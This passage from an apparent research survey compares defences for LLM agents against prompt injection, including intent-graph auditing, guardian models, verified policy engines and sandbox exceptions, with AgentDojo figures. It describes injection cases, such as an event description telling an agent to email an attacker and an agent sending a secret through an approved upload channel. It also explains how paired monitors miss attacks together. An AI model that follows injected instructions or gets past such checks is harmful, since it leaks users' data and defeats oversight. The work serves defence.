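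*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar trade-off on newly generated attacks. Without a defence, 17.5% succeeded. PromptArmor reduced this to 7.5% with 90% utility, and CaMeL to 2.5% with 27.5% utility. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 cases, so PromptArmor may have let through only two more attacks than CaMeL (three against one).

Adaptive attacks exposed a weakness in systems that mix code with a model's judgement. When Ma and colleagues adapted attacks to DRIFT on a GPT-4o-mini agent, the attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. They link this to DRIFT's use of a model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. DRIFT and Progent still kept attack success to at most 11% in AgentDojo on requests that leave the choice of action to an email or web page. For many of these requests, however, the two systems permitted only tools that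 read data, which blocks the attack along with any legitimate task that requires the agent to change something.

None of these studies compares an auditor that reads the agent's reasoning with a machine-checked enforcement system. PromptArmor reads incoming text, not the agent's reasoning, and neither CaMeL nor ToolFence has a machine-checked proof.

### An intent graph with a second opinion

A model can also be limited to reviewing calls that code has flagged. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) does this in three steps.

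First, before the agent reads any untrusted text, GPT-5.2 writes an intent graph from the user's request and the full list of tools. Each node is a goal, with the tools that may serve it and any argument values the request determines. Arrows show which goals must come first. Writing the graph takes one model call and a median of 3.6 seconds per task.

Second, ordinary code checks every tool call against the graph, in a median of 5.7 microseconds. It mainly checks whether the tool belongs to a goal whose prerequisites are complete and whether the arguments meet that goal's conditions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a networking event and a list of who is invited. The graph contains only calendar and contact lookups. If the event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker, the code blocks the email because no goal permits it.

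Third, a reasoning model called the guardian reviews the flagged calls. It receives the request, the graph, the earlier calls and the flagged call, but no tool outputs. It can run short expressions, for example to test whether a recipient appears in the request. It then releases the call or keeps the flag, and the flag stays if any error occurs. The median review takes 3.6 seconds.

Shavit applied the audit to recorded AgentDojo runs of a GPT-4o agent from May 2024, using 76 tasks held back from development. An attack counts as successful if it worked in the original run and the code would not have flagged its first harmful call. A harmless task counts as completed if the original agent completed it and the code flags none of its calls.

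| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.7% | – | 67.1% |
| Permitted tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 60.1% |
| Tools and arguments, with lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 48.7% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 41.7% |
| AgentDojo's tool filter | 6.5% | – | 69.7% |

The third row exempts calls that only read the user's own data, such as an email search, because an attack usually does its damage when the agent later writes or sends something. Fetching web pages is not exempt, since a web address can carry data out. The exemption did not change attack success at the harmful step. Counting from the first malicious call, including lookups, raises the full audit's attack success from 2.0% to 3.3%.

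Most of the protection comes from the list of permitted tools. AgentDojo's filter also has a model choose the tools in advance, and it reached an attack success rate of 6.5% without reducing utility. Checking arguments and order can lower attack success further, but the code flags many more harmless tasks. Some of these flags only call for a review. If reviewers approved every task flagged for review, the third row's utility would be 61.4%.

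Shavit tested the guardian on one of the three graphs generated for each task. With lookups exempt, the guardian released 7 of the 28 harmless calls still flagged and none of the 226 harmful ones. The share of harmless tasks with a flag fell from 27.6% to 21.1%, and attack success stayed at 5.3%.

These attacks were not written to persuade the guardian, but an attacker can influence the arguments it reads. If the guardian released just 3% of the flagged calls in otherwise successful attacks, the attack success rate would rise from 5.3% to about 6.5%, the same as the tool filter's.

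The comparison with the filter is also uneven, because the filter's figures come from live runs and the audit's come from a replay. A replay can overstate security, since a live agent might find another way to reach the attacker's goal after a refusal. It can also understate utility, since the agent might find another way to finish the user's task. Shavit therefore doesn't claim that the audit beats the filter.

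A live pilot could not settle the question because GPT-5.2 read the injected text in all 20 attacked runs but never followed it, even without a defence. Shavit did not run the defended versions, since the audit had nothing to prevent. If the runs were independent, zero successes in 20 would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 14%.

Other 2026 tests ran into the same problem. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two models resisted every undefended attack in AgentDojo's banking application, so adding a strict list of known payees had no measurable benefit. The list also reduced utility from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee. But a model that resists AgentDojo's standard attacks may still need a defence. The model in *The Devil is in the Context* also resisted all the selected original cases, yet 17.5% of the new attacks succeeded.

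### Independent and correlated misses

Suppose a prompted auditor misses 17% of attacks, as AlignmentCheck did in Meta's test, and a policy check misses 10%. If an action needs approval from both, an attack gets through only when both miss it. As with an agent and its auditor, the risk depends on how often the two fail together. If the misses are independent, 0.17 × 0.10, or 1.7%, of attacks get through. If the policy check misses half of the attacks that the auditor misses, 8.5% get through. If the auditor misses every attack that the policy check misses, 10% get through, and the auditor adds nothing.

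The way the two verdicts are combined matters just as much. Suppose the auditor also flags 2.5% of harmless actions and the policy check 5%. The results would be as follows, with the possible range in brackets:

| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Block if either objects | 1.7% (0% to 10%) | 7.4% (5% to 7.5%) |
| Block only if both object | 25.3% (17% to 27%) | 0.1% (0% to 2.5%) |

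Under the second rule, either monitor can let an attack through, so the pair misses more attacks than the weaker monitor alone, unless the weaker monitor already misses every attack the other one does. This rule applies whenever a model may release what the code has blocked. The second stage of Claude Code's auto mode makes the same trade-off.

Code and models may miss different things. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) introduced 120 faults into test runs, and ordinary code detected 110 of them. The other ten were summaries that dropped one of the user's restrictions but kept every identifier that code could match. Adding model-based checks caught eight of these ten, with no false alarms on 120 harmless runs. However, Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the checks, and real attacks may not divide so clearly into those that code can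 detect and those that need a model.

The auditor and the verified check are more likely to miss the same harmful action when the request is vague. If a user writes "clean up the old files", the model that writes the policy and the model that audits the run may both treat a colleague's files as included. Using the same model for both jobs makes this more likely. An attacker can also search for attacks that get past both layers. Even if only 1.7% of a fixed set do, an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

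### Adding denials and granting exceptions

Let *F* be the set of actions that a verified check allows and *M* the set that a model allows. If an action needs approval from both, the allowed set is

*F ∩ M ⊆ F*

The model can only remove actions from the set, so an action that the check forbids stays forbidden. The proof about Alice's assistant already covers this case, because an auditor that holds back some requests only changes which requests reach the code. So the guarantee holds even if an attacker completely controls the auditor, though the attacker could then stop the assistant from working. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) states the principle as "another restriction must never give an agent more".

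This argument applies to guarantees that something never happens. An extra denial can break a guarantee that something eventually happens, such as a receipt after every refund. An extra denial can also reveal a secret. Suppose an auditor reads Alice's private notes and blocks her reply to a meeting request whenever the notes mention a job interview. Someone who knows this rule can infer the interview from the missing reply. A proof of secrecy must therefore include the auditor, or the auditor must not receive the secret.

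If the model can instead approve actions that the check denied, the allowed set becomes *F ∪ M*. An attacker then needs to mislead only the model, and the original guarantee no longer holds.

Singh and Srinivasa measured how an exception can undo a restriction, although the component that granted it in their main experiments was ordinary code. A coding agent had to upload status reports from a sandbox without network access. The sandbox stopped every attack but also blocked the legitimate uploads. They then let a program outside the sandbox send any request that a guard had approved. The guard checked the destination but not the content:

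| | Attacks that caused harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sandbox alone | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Sandbox with approved exceptions | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

In the four harmful runs, the agent sent a secret to the approved destination. A rule that searched outgoing messages for lines from the secret file still let two of the 36 attacks succeed.

In a smaller follow-up, the program could send only one fixed public message. This stopped both attacks but also both legitimate uploads, because the agent had formatted the line breaks differently. A revised rule that accepted harmless formatting variations let both legitimate uploads through and still stopped both attacks. Singh and Srinivasa prove that the revised rule accepts no other content, so the exception can be described exactly and included in the guarantee.

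A policy language can also separate rules that a model may relax from rules that it may not. In *Tether* (2026), a verified policy engine, a grant takes effect only when no ordinary rule covers the action, and nothing can override a requirement. When no ordinary rule covers an action and the default is to deny it, *Tether* allows the action if and only if a grant permits it and it meets every requirement.

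For example, a developer could make the £1,000 daily limit a requirement and deny payments to new suppliers by default. A model could then approve a new supplier, but no approval could raise the daily total above £1,000. The proof about the total would still hold, but the developer could no longer claim that only known suppliers get paid, and protection against a fraudulent supplier would depend on the model's judgement.

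ToolFence's judge can grant missing permissions in a similar way. The code then rechecks the exact arguments and limits how often the agent can use the permission. This stops the agent from getting one payment approved and making a different one, but it doesn't show that the judge was right to approve the payment.

A developer can find out what an override puts at risk by assuming that the model approves everything it can. Any property that still holds doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Shavit's guardian can release any flagged call, including a bank transfer, so under this assumption attack success returns to 45.7%, the rate with no defence. Code could stop the guardian from releasing payments to accounts that the user's request doesn't name. That would restore a guarantee about who gets paid, but the agent could no longer pay an invoice whose account number appears only in an email.
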